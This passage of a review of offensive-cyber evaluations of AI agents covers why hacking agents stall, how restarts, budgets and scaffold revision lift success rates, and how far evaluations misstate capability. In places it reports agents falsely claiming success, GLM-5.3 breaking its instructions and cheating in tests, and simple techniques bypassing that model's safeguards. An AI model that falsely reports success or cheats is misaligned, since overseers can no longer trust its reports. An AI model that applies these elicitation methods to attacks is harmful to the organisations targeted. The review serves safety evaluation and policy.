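GPT-5.1 may have repeated itself more partly because it made fewer false claims of success. In PentestGPT's failed runs, GPT-4.1 misjudged its success 32% of the time and GPT-5.1 7%. A run ended when the agent reported that it had finished, so a model that makes this mistake less often keeps working and has more opportunities to repeat itself. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, some of the extra repetition is a side effect of better judgement. Regardless, a repetition rate measured in one scaffold does not describe the model in general.

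### Stuck runs, old and new

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) closely compared a few runs of the original PentestGPT, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a newer autonomous version, using Claude Opus 4.8. The older system solved the easiest of three practice machines but stalled on the other two. The newer one solved all three every time, so the controlled comparison gave no failures of it to study.

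The researchers reviewed three stalled runs of the older system and found fixation in all of them. Their definitions almost guarantee this result. A run is stalled if the agent stops producing new findings and does not try a meaningfully different approach, and fixation means varying a failing tactic without changing the broader approach.

Other events in those runs are more revealing. In one, the agent already had limited access to the machine and spent about six rounds trying variations of one method for gaining full control. It never found the stored login details that would have worked. In another, it misread a clue to a password and then guessed passwords for about ten rounds. In the third, it repeated an earlier analysis as though it had forgotten the result, misread a different clue, and was still acting on that misreading when the run ended.

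Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the agents had the evidence they needed but did not turn it into a plan, and that memory was not the main limit. That fits the first run best. In the other two, the agent misread the evidence, which would have left it stuck even if it readily changed course. Showing the clue to the same model in a new conversation would help distinguish misreading from a failure to change course. The forgetting in the third run may also have come from the scaffold, which kept only about the last forty messages. Adding a memory layer to both systems did not improve results, but the researchers never tried it with the older system on the two machines where that system stalled.

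They also ran the newer scaffold three times on a longer target, with Claude Opus 5 as the model, and here the agents looked under-committed. Each run reached its limit of 60 decisions after creating 56 to 59 tasks, 24 to 26 for surveying the target and 27 to 32 for testing possible weaknesses. Two of the final records contain no attempt to exploit a weakness, and the third contains four, none of which gained access. No two tasks had the same objective, so the agents had not forgotten their earlier work, but they kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller questions.

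But an agent that has found nothing promising is right to keep looking, and it is unclear from the transcripts whether these agents had found enough to act on. The scaffold may also have led the agents to take small steps, because the planning model could add only one task at a time. One run also lost an exploitation task when the target crashed and the researchers resumed from an earlier state. Researchers could test under-commitment directly by forking a run and requiring one copy of the agent to choose its best lead and act on it.

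These six runs can't show that newer agents have replaced one fault with the other, because the model, scaffold and targets all changed. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes a set of exercises on which some agents gave up too soon and others kept repeating failed commands. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost.

### What happened when researchers changed one thing

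In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open-source penetration-testing scaffolds and two general coding agents. More than fifteen researchers spent four months reviewing over 1,500 transcripts. For two of the tasks, they sorted 30 runs, two per system, by how far the agent got. They also changed the model or removed a scaffold's library of reference material, which makes their diagnoses easier to check.

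One task used a publicly known flaw in web-server software. In 30 runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent succeeded in eight, never connected the software to the flaw in five, and identified the flaw but failed to exploit it fully in 17. In all 17, it gained a lesser form of access and never tried to extend it in the way the task required. This looks much like the Einstellung effect, with a partial success keeping the agent from looking further.

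The tests that changed the reference material suggest instead that DeepSeek-V3.2 lacked knowledge. It succeeded both times in a scaffold whose library included a worked example of this attack, but failed when the researchers removed the library. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed the task fairly reliably. Still, DeepSeek-V3.2 had some of the skill, since it succeeded in six of the 28 runs in the other scaffolds. If each new run had the same chance, an attacker who started ten would have about a 91% chance of at least one success.

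The other task required the agent to combine several weaknesses. In ten runs the agent did not find them all, in eleven it found them but did not try to combine them, in four it tried to combine them and failed, and in five it succeeded. Each success came from a different system, which failed in its other run. Peng and colleagues credit two of the successes to scaffolds that keep an explicit record of findings, but the two general coding agents did equally well with only simple instructions. Three scaffolds that never succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded consistently with Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker model was therefore a large part of the problem, but the stronger one may have done better because it knew more or because it changed course sooner.

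Reference material can mislead agents, although the same kind of help supplied a missing resource in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. Of six scaffolds with a reference library, three scored clearly higher without it, and one of those rose from 42 to 57 points. The transcripts suggest that documents about the wrong kind of target led agents to try the wrong attack.

Some of the model's apparent faults came from the scaffold. On some tasks, GPT-5.2 seemed to give up after about 20 of its 100 rounds because the scaffold ended the run whenever the model replied without a tool call. In another run, an agent worked out how to combine the weaknesses, but then mistook the output of its own test for the hidden flag and stopped.

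*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports an especially clear case of missing resources. The planning agent recognised every challenge of one type, but every attempt failed because the attack needs a web browser, which the scaffold did not include.

### Would more time have helped?

The way a run ends is a poor guide to why it failed. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied 852 failed runs at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Half ended when the money ran out and a quarter when the agent gave up, but the split depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's Codex model gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of money in 95%. In *CTFusion* (2026), 45% of 2,866 failed attempts ended at the cost limit and 24% ended when the agent gave up.

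Benkraouda and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones. Every model repeated commands more in its failed runs. In successful runs, the models more often moved on from analysing the program to writing code that solved the challenge.

Repetition may partly be a sign that the task is hard, so comparisons that ignore difficulty can be misleading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

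To test their diagnosis, Benkraouda and colleagues told agents to keep going if they had given up, and gave a larger budget or more planning rounds to agents that had run out. Each change fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures it targeted. The researchers conclude that the agents had reached the limit of their competence.

The experiment suggests that a slightly larger budget would not have solved most of these tasks. It is weaker evidence against fixation, because all of the changes let the agent continue the same way for longer, which does little to help a fixated agent. The researchers also did not rerun the failed tasks with the original settings, so some of the successes after the changes may have been luck.

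The better evidence for missing skill is the step at which runs failed. On the harder set of challenges, 76% of successful runs recognised the central operation of the program, compared with 46% of failed ones, although both groups did equally well at the previous step. Fixation could also explain this gap, because an agent that spends its whole run on the wrong part of a program won't recognise the central operation.

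### What transcripts can establish on their own

Some faults are plain from a single transcript, though they don't show that the agent could have done better. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, the agent repeated an edit that the software had earlier rejected with an instruction not to try it again. An error message can show that a tool was missing, and the raw output can show that a claimed success was false.

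Other runs of the same task can sometimes fill this gap without a new experiment. Yu and colleagues report the share of runs that succeeded and the share of tasks that each combination of scaffold and model solved at least once in three attempts. These figures imply that 60 of the 291 failed runs (21%) were on tasks that the same combination solved in another attempt. A complete lack of skill or resources can't explain those failures, but either fixation or ordinary bad luck could explain some of them.

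The other 231 failures were on tasks that the system failed in all three runs. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five would fail three runs in a row about half the time, so the system may also have been able to solve many of these tasks. Testing this would take more runs, and any tasks the system still never solved would need to be retried with a hint, a fork or a different scaffold.

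## How much do restarts, bigger budgets and better scaffolds recover?

Plain restarts recover a modest share of failed hacking runs, mostly within the first few attempts. Longer runs and better scaffolds often recover more, but it is harder to tell why. A new scaffold may get the agent to try a different approach, or it may give the agent a tool or knowledge it lacked.

### More runs

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of restarts by running a deliberately simple scaffold sixteen times on every task. The tasks were CTF problems from university-level competitions, penetration tests, and attacks on software with publicly known flaws. The known-flaw tasks came in two versions, one of which described the flaw to the agent. The table shows results averaged over four models. The last column gives the results when a language model revised the scaffold after each round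 of failures, with at most sixteen runs in total.

| Tasks | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Up to 16 runs, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University CTF | 19.3% | 24.9% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| Penetration tests | 32.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| Known flaws, not described | 14.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| Known flaws, described | 18.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Average | 21.4% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 43.0% |

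Going from one run to four added 6.7 points, and the next twelve runs added only 1.4. Altogether, the fifteen extra runs recovered about a tenth of the tasks that a single run would fail.

The early gain from restarts is consistent with either fixation or ordinary bad luck, because every restart also came with a full new budget. The agent may still have been able to solve some of the tasks it failed all sixteen times, since sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17% per run.

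The last twelve runs added 3.6 points when the agent had a description of the flaw, but only 0.3 when it didn't. Restarts seem to help more when the agent has the information that leads to a working approach, which suggests that many of the failures without the description came from missing information.

Wei and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they ran their model up to ten times. Training the model on 33 transcripts of its own successes improved its results on new tasks from the same competition. After twice as much training, it did better in single runs on the tasks it had practised, but its attempts became more alike and it gained less from extra runs.

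### Longer runs

Wei and colleagues raised the limit on each run from 10 turns to 30. Success rates rose at first, but then the agents got stuck in loops or ran out of context. Newer models make better use of extra time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released around November 2025 kept improving up to these limits, while older ones gained less from larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

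These late successes are evidence that the agents had needed a bigger budget. They also show that an agent can go a long time without success and still recover without a restart. But AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their history when it grew too long. This may have worked partly like a restart, so the gain may not come from extra time alone. AISI says it can't tell precisely how much the scaffold contributed and how much the model did.

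The published results compare only runs of different lengths. Comparing one run of 50 million tokens with five runs of 10 million would have helped to distinguish slow agents from those prone to fixation.

Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. At that rate, raising the budget from 50 to 250 million tokens would add only as many points as raising it from 10 to 50 million. A 50-million-token run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Single runs were cheap, but the cost added up when testing many tasks several times each.

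Irregular proposes measuring **cost per success**, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a run costs $4 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs $40 on average. If a longer run costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs only $25. But if doubling the budget to $20 raises the success rate only to 42%, the cost per success rises to about $48. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks. It starts to rise when most of the extra spending goes to runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or is following a dead end.

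The right budget also depends on the task. The Decoder, a news site, reports on an AISI analysis of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The tokens an agent needed rose steeply with the time a human expert would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Extra computing helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code, and did little when feedback was missing or delayed. AISI adds that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

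Models given the same budget still perform very differently. On AISI's practice network The Last Ones, evaluators allowed every model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the leading US models reached step 28.5 of the attack on average, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the step counts understate the gaps between models. The step counts also don't show whether the weaker models lacked a skill, got stuck, or needed more tokens.

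The same number of tokens also costs different amounts depending on the model. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token test on AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could start about 70 runs with DeepSeek. The value of those extra runs depends on how soon the gains from restarts flatten out, as they did for the models Fan and colleagues tested.

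### Revising the setup after each failure

An attacker can use the transcript of a failed run to change the agent's next attempt instead of simply running the same agent again. In the simplest version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model read its last failed transcript and revised the task description before trying again. This took one extra model call per attempt, worked better than plain restarts, and was the most effective of their five methods on a small budget. Their gain of more than 40% was relative to a single-run success rate of 58%, so the best result was above 80%.

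The model received no outside help, so the gain can't come from added knowledge about hacking in general. It could come from dropping an approach that had failed, or from keeping something the failed run had discovered about the target. Giving the agent only those discoveries, with no advice on what to try next, would help separate these explanations. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set had only 36 tasks and the headline figure uses each method's best result within the budget.

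Fan and colleagues changed much more. After each failure, a language model diagnosed the problem and revised the agent's strategy, its instructions for using tools, the way it received output, and its library of specialist knowledge. The system kept several versions of the agent and developed the most promising ones further. With at most sixteen runs per task, the share of tasks solved was 13.6 percentage points higher than with sixteen plain runs.

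It also used 17.5% fewer tokens on average, so a larger budget does not explain the gain. But the revised agents may not have been more efficient. The search stopped as soon as one version succeeded, whereas the researchers ran the original agent sixteen times even if it had already solved the task.

In one example, the original agent missed a clue in the target's responses and spent its whole budget on a dead end. After three rounds of revision, the agent used the clue and solved the task in 18 steps. The revisions supplied both a new strategy and specialist knowledge, so the original agent may have failed because of fixation, missing knowledge, or both. The main results don't separate these explanations either. When the agent had no description of the flaw, revising the scaffold raised its average success rate to 30.6%, the same rate that sixteen plain runs achieved with the description.

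Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler method in which the agent kept a written list of lessons for each task and updated it over sixteen attempts. With Kimi K2.5, this scored 3.6 points higher than sixteen plain runs on the CTF problems and 7.5 points higher on the undescribed flaws, but 6.1 points lower on the penetration tests. The full system gained between 12 and 18 points on the same tasks, so passing on lessons is not enough to explain its advantage. The difference may arise because the written list follows a single line of attempts, where a wrong conclusion can affect all the later ones, while the full system can discard a version that has gone wrong. But the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

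Revising an agent can also get stuck on one kind of change. A method designed for coding agents, which rewrites the agent's own program, solved only 10 of the 40 undescribed-flaw tasks with Kimi K2.5, compared with 15 for the full system. The agents were new each time, but 72% of the versions changed only how the agent called its tools.

### Helping the agent decide when to switch

Deng and colleagues redesigned PentestGPT around their diagnosis that agents can't judge how hard an approach will be. The new scaffold estimates difficulty from how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how well earlier attempts at the same approach worked, and how full the context is. It uses the estimate to decide whether to gather more information, attack, or drop the approach. The scaffold also has better tools, a library of reference material and a separate memory.

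To find out what each part contributed, the researchers added them one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on.

| Scaffold | Web exercises solved | Practice machines fully controlled (of 13) | Company-network computers compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty estimates and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
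| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools and reference material gave the largest gain on the short web exercises and none on the company network. That gain suggests the agent had lacked resources and knowledge, which were added together. Fixation better explains the effect of the next step, which mainly helps the agent choose among routes. But this step also gives the agent an organised record of what it has tried, and poor record-keeping can look like fixation.

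The researchers tested the difficulty estimates only in an agent that already had the better tools. The estimates added 9 points on the web exercises, but they might have added more or less without those tools. On the company network, each gain was a single computer.

Deng and colleagues also report that difficulty estimates cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps did not change. These rates make sense as shares of the original number of failures. They can't be shares of the remaining failures, because the share of capability gaps would then have risen from 42% to 73%. The estimates would therefore have prevented about 31 of every 100 failures. This roughly matches the result on the web exercises, where the share left unsolved fell from 32% to 23%, a relative drop of 28%.

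The redesigned agent changed course more readily. On the thirteen practice machines, it explored 7.8 routes on average, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and followed each for about 5 steps instead of 12 before switching. An average of 2.6 switches per machine led to a route that worked, up from 0.4. These figures compare the complete systems, so the better tools may have helped the new routes succeed.

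Switching sooner also led the redesigned scaffold to fail on one of the thirteen machines, where the solution involved a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service and tried to test it, but abandoned that approach after three failures because the estimated difficulty had risen too high. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can't distinguish a hard problem from an unfamiliar one. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, this failure would count as a tradeoff.

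Despite its extra planning, the redesigned scaffold made 23% fewer calls to the model than the average older scaffold on the web exercises. It made 18% more on the company network, where a typical attempt cost $28.50.

### A harder test of planning

The published scores of the redesigned PentestGPT may be too high. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PentestGPT's underlying agent searched for solutions posted online. The system did complete 10 of 13 machines in a live competition whose official solutions were not yet public, so it can't have relied entirely on published answers. But no other scaffold competed under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show how much the redesign helped.

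Li and colleagues built a scaffold called MazeRunner, in which one agent plans, one acts and one reviews failures, using a shared record of tasks and findings. They tested it on ten practice machines released after the models' training data ended, with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt. They told the agents not to use published solutions, checked the transcripts, and discarded anything an agent did after opening a solution.

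With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed 47.7% of the steps across the ten machines, compared with 36.2% for the redesigned PentestGPT and 34.2% for Claude Code. It gained at least ordinary user access on six machines, compared with two each for the other scaffolds.

MazeRunner's advantage over PentestGPT is less certain than it looks from these totals, because each scaffold tried each machine only once with each model. With Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed 17 more steps than PentestGPT, 7 of them on one machine. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed only 4 more, all on that same machine. One lucky or unlucky run on that machine would change the result considerably.

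Tests that removed parts of MazeRunner provide better evidence. On five machines, the complete system with GPT-5.2 finished 73.5% of the steps. Without the reviewer, it finished 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens, largely because it kept following dead ends. This is some of the clearest evidence for fixation in these experiments, because the complete system did better with fewer tokens. But the reviewer also corrects misread errors and identifies missing requirements, so not all of the gain comes from abandoning dead ends.

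Removing the shared record lowered completion to 58.8% and raised token use by about 27%, as the agent re-explored parts of the target. This suggests that missing memory was the problem. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers chose machines that the complete system had already broken into. If it had succeeded on some of them by luck, the reduced versions would look worse by comparison even if the removed parts did nothing.

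Agents with better planning failed for different reasons. Li and colleagues found planning errors in 5 of MazeRunner's 17 failed runs and faulty code or attack attempts in 9. In the redesigned PentestGPT's 19 failed runs, they found planning errors in 13 and faulty code or attack attempts in 7. They suggest that the agents with better planning may have got far enough to reach steps they couldn't carry out, but say that their data can't establish this.

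On one of the hardest machines, MazeRunner spent much of its effort on common attacks and missed an unusual route that would have worked. It had a reviewer, a task list and a record of its findings, but the model still ranked familiar approaches first. After a restart, it would probably have tried the same approaches first again.

### When better memory changed nothing

Lovelace and colleagues tested the common idea that agents fail long tasks because they forget what they found earlier. They added notes on which parts of a target the agent had examined, which the planner could read before choosing the next step. The newer version of PentestGPT already solved all three practice machines without the notes, so the notes could reduce the effort it needed but not increase the number of machines it solved.

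On one machine, three runs with notes averaged 9.0 decisions and $5.98, and three without averaged 9.3 decisions and $5.99. On another, the average fell from 9.0 decisions without notes to 6.3 with them, but the difference is probably chance. Even without notes, the agents never repeated a discovery task with the same objective on any of the machines, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent. Runs also varied widely, with the cost of those without notes on a single machine ranging from $1.84 to $10.28.

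On the first of those two machines, the planner read the notes before 16 of its 27 decisions, so the agents were not simply ignoring them.

The notes also used up time and turns. In the older version of PentestGPT, the model had to update them after every step. Its average thinking time per step nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds, and it needed just as many steps. While preparing the newer version, the researchers saw an agent spend so many turns looking things up that it ended one step short of full control of a machine. They then restricted the notes to the planner.

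Lovelace and colleagues did not try the notes on the longer target, where the newer agents stalled. On that target, too, the agents remembered their earlier work, so notes on what they had already examined would probably not have made them act on it.

These results don't contradict the gains from memory in the other two systems. MazeRunner re-explored old ground without its shared record, a problem that memory could fix. Memory also added 8 points to the redesigned PentestGPT on web exercises, but that gain is harder to attribute to less forgetting because the exercises are so short. The memory component also selects which parts of the history the model sees, so it may have helped by hiding old failures, which would reduce fixation rather than restore lost information.

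### Do scaffolds matter less with stronger models?

Some scaffolds were built to make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as a short context or poor knowledge of security tools. Deng and colleagues argue that the differences between scaffolds therefore shrink as models improve. Five older scaffolds solved between 27% and 39% of the web exercises with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The best scaffold solved 44% more exercises than the worst with GPT-4o, and 22.5% more with GPT-5.

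The gap in points shrank less, from 12 to 9, and did not keep shrinking. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the same scaffolds were still 9 to 11 points apart. Deng and colleagues report that the gap on the thirteen practice machines fell from two machines to one, but they leave out a scaffold specialised for company networks, which solved four with either model. With that scaffold included, the gap grew from two to four. The results support the claim that a better model helped most of the older scaffolds, but they are only weak evidence that it made the choice between them unimportant.

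Specialised scaffolds can also fail to beat a simple one. On the tasks that Fan and colleagues used, with four attempts per task, scaffolds designed by security researchers averaged 24% with a single agent and 28% with several. A deliberately simple scaffold also averaged 28%. Only revising the simple scaffold for each target brought a large improvement. Adding more to a scaffold can even make an agent worse, as Peng and colleagues found with reference libraries.

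Changing the model can make a much larger difference than restarts, bigger budgets or better scaffolds. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest practice network so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. All three models had their safeguards against hacking switched off. The success rates alone don't show whether the newer models had more skill or changed course sooner.

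GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A setup error had given the model a head start and no security team was watching the network, so it might do worse from the intended starting point or against active defenders.

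## How far do failed evaluations understate offensive capability?

In the best-measured case, one run per task showed about half of what an attacker could achieve with the same model by making up to sixteen attempts and revising the scaffold after each round of failures. Other evaluations overstate capability by as much, for example by accepting an agent's false reports of success. No single correction fits every evaluation, but an evaluator can usually work out whether a result is too high or too low, and sometimes roughly by how much.

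### Why a failed run gives only a lower bound

An attacker can choose the setup, meaning the scaffold, the prompts, the budget and the number of runs. What a model can do for that attacker is the success rate of the best setup within reach:

capability for the attacker = max P(success | setup), over all setups the attacker could use

An evaluator tests only a few of these setups. If one of them succeeds on 30% of tasks, an attacker could copy it and do at least as well, so 30% is a lower bound. If every run fails, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't rule out any level of capability. The argument holds only if the successes are genuine and the attacker has access to everything in the tested setup.

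Partial progress gives a more useful bound on capability than the fact of failure alone. Lovelace and colleagues tested the older version of PentestGPT with a freely downloadable model on ordinary university computers. It completed about half the subtasks on machines it never finished. An attacker who could do the remaining steps by hand would already benefit from it.

Failures also put an upper limit on the likely success rate, but only for the tested setup. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an example from Cooling Tower, one of AISI's practice networks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, completed the network in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If two equally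 good models had three successes between them in twenty runs, one model would have all three about 21% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because several models scored zero, but the result doesn't show that any particular one of them is unable to complete the network.

### How large is the error?

The table collects measured effects from this review and from experiments on hacking agents described earlier.

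| What the evaluation does | Effect on the score | Measured size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs each task once instead of four times | Too low | 21% instead of 28% | Fan and colleagues |
| Repeats one setup sixteen times instead of revising it | Too low | 30% instead of 43% | Fan and colleagues |
| Stops at 10 million tokens instead of 50 million | Too low | Misses about 8% of tasks | AISI |
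| Counts impossible tasks as failures | Too low | About two-thirds of the corrected score | Epoch AI |
| Accepts the agent's own reports of success | Too high | 37% instead of 19% | Yu and colleagues |
| Describes the flaw to the agent | Too high for an attacker who must find it | 31% instead of 17% | Fan and colleagues |

The figure for impossible tasks comes from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws. Its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. A model that succeeds on 292 of the 898 scores 33%, but it has solved about half of the solvable ones.

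These effects come from different models and tasks, so multiplying them would be a mistake. The most useful guide is the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which the success rate rose from 21% with one run to 43% with revisions. Revisions therefore recovered roughly a quarter of the tasks that a single run failed. For an evaluation with one run per task, a simple scaffold and reliable checks, a quarter of the failures is a reasonable first guess at what a modest attacker could recover. That would raise a score from 20% to 40%, or from 80% to 85%. The guess rests mainly on one study, and it applies only where the attacker can retry freely.

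### What could an attacker add?

To improve on a first guess, an evaluator has to decide which attacker to imitate. AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to model threat actors.

Even an attacker with a modest budget may spend much more than an evaluator spends on one task. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. That $1,000 would buy about a hundred of the 50-million-token runs in AISI's budget experiment.

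Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations. Five gave the agent repeated attempts, between 3 and 30 per task, but none let the attacker revise the prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes or redesign the scaffold.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between scores. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's review report success on a single attempt, and others report success within 8, 12 or 16 attempts. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of them would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with 8, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16. The gaps are smaller when runs tend to fail in the same way.

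A lower bound also goes out of date. People keep building better scaffolds while a model is in use, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it. Anthropic's first safety policy tried to allow for progress with a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to ensure that testing would reveal danger before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in an October 2024 entry in its history of the policy, that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It is more practical to date each negative result and repeat the failed tasks whenever a clearly better scaffold appears.

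### Why some evaluations overstate the danger

Some successes are not genuine. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Breaking a test's rules doesn't by itself invalidate a success, since a real attacker would ignore them too. But a success isn't evidence of offensive capability if it depends on a shortcut that wouldn't exist outside the test, such as an answer the evaluator accidentally left within reach.

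Tests on public targets may overstate capability, because models may have seen the solutions in training. The three machines on which Lovelace and colleagues compared old and new agents all have published solutions. Reading the transcripts and scoring each subtask showed how far the agents got, but could not rule out memorised answers. Some memorised knowledge is real capability, since an attacker benefits from a model that knows about published flaws in common software, but remembering the route through one practice machine helps only on that machine.

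Evaluators also give hints. Yu and colleagues told their agents which flaw to use, and several benchmarks in Epoch AI's review describe the flaw to the model. These tests therefore measure exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack, and not the search for the weakness. But some real attackers get the same hint. In the Firefox experiment, the published fixes revealed where the flaws were.

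Scoring can also be lenient. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program using a particular flaw, but Epoch AI notes that the prompt doesn't clearly rule out other flaws. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. ExploitGym switches off standard protections that an ordinary computer would have on.

Practice networks are easier than well-defended real ones. AISI's have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas an attacker may get only one attempt at a live target. The attacker can compensate by studying the target, building a copy and practising on it first. The attacker may also not care which organisation they breach. An attacker with a 5% chance of success who tries each of a hundred organisations once would expect five successes, assuming the first failed attack doesn't warn the others.

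### Which negative findings have later results overturned?

Several findings that no model could do a task held for only months. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Mythos 5 36.7%. GPT-6 Astra likewise completed AISI's hardest network after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Success by a newer model can quickly make a finding about AI in general outdated, but it doesn't show that evaluators underrated Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol.

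The experiments that kept the same model but changed its setup are better evidence that failed evaluations understate capability. PentestGPT solved more exercises once it had the missing documentation. Fan and colleagues' system revised the scaffolds of agents that had repeatedly failed, and those agents then succeeded.

Evaluators can also test the wrong version of a model. Some early comparisons that found Mythos Preview about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a version of Mythos Preview from earlier in its development. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

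The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This could reflect a better model, but spending also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. If spending explains much of the rise, earlier models could have found many of these flaws with similar funding, so their record understated what they could do.

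The case of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, points the other way. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

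### How long does a negative finding about open models last?

Developers of closed models can monitor users and block some requests. Capabilities become harder to control when an open-weight model catches up, so the length of the delay affects how much comfort a negative finding offers. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's hacking index to estimate it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

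| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

The estimate of six to seven months compares the best open model available in October with the closed models of March and April. By release date, GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models on either side of it by only four or five months. Mantell and Stewart also advise caution because some scores are based on only a few tests.

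AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a similar gap of four to seven months for earlier open models. AISI says it probably underestimated those models slightly because it didn't try to optimise the setup for them. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning is the obstacle, a better scaffold could narrow the gap without a new model.

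Refusals by open-weight models offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open models. An evaluator who counts an open-weight model's refusal as an inability will therefore underestimate the model's capability.

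### What do the rules say about elicitation?

The most specific requirement is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies may follow the code or comply with the EU's AI Act in another way. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was set to begin a year later.

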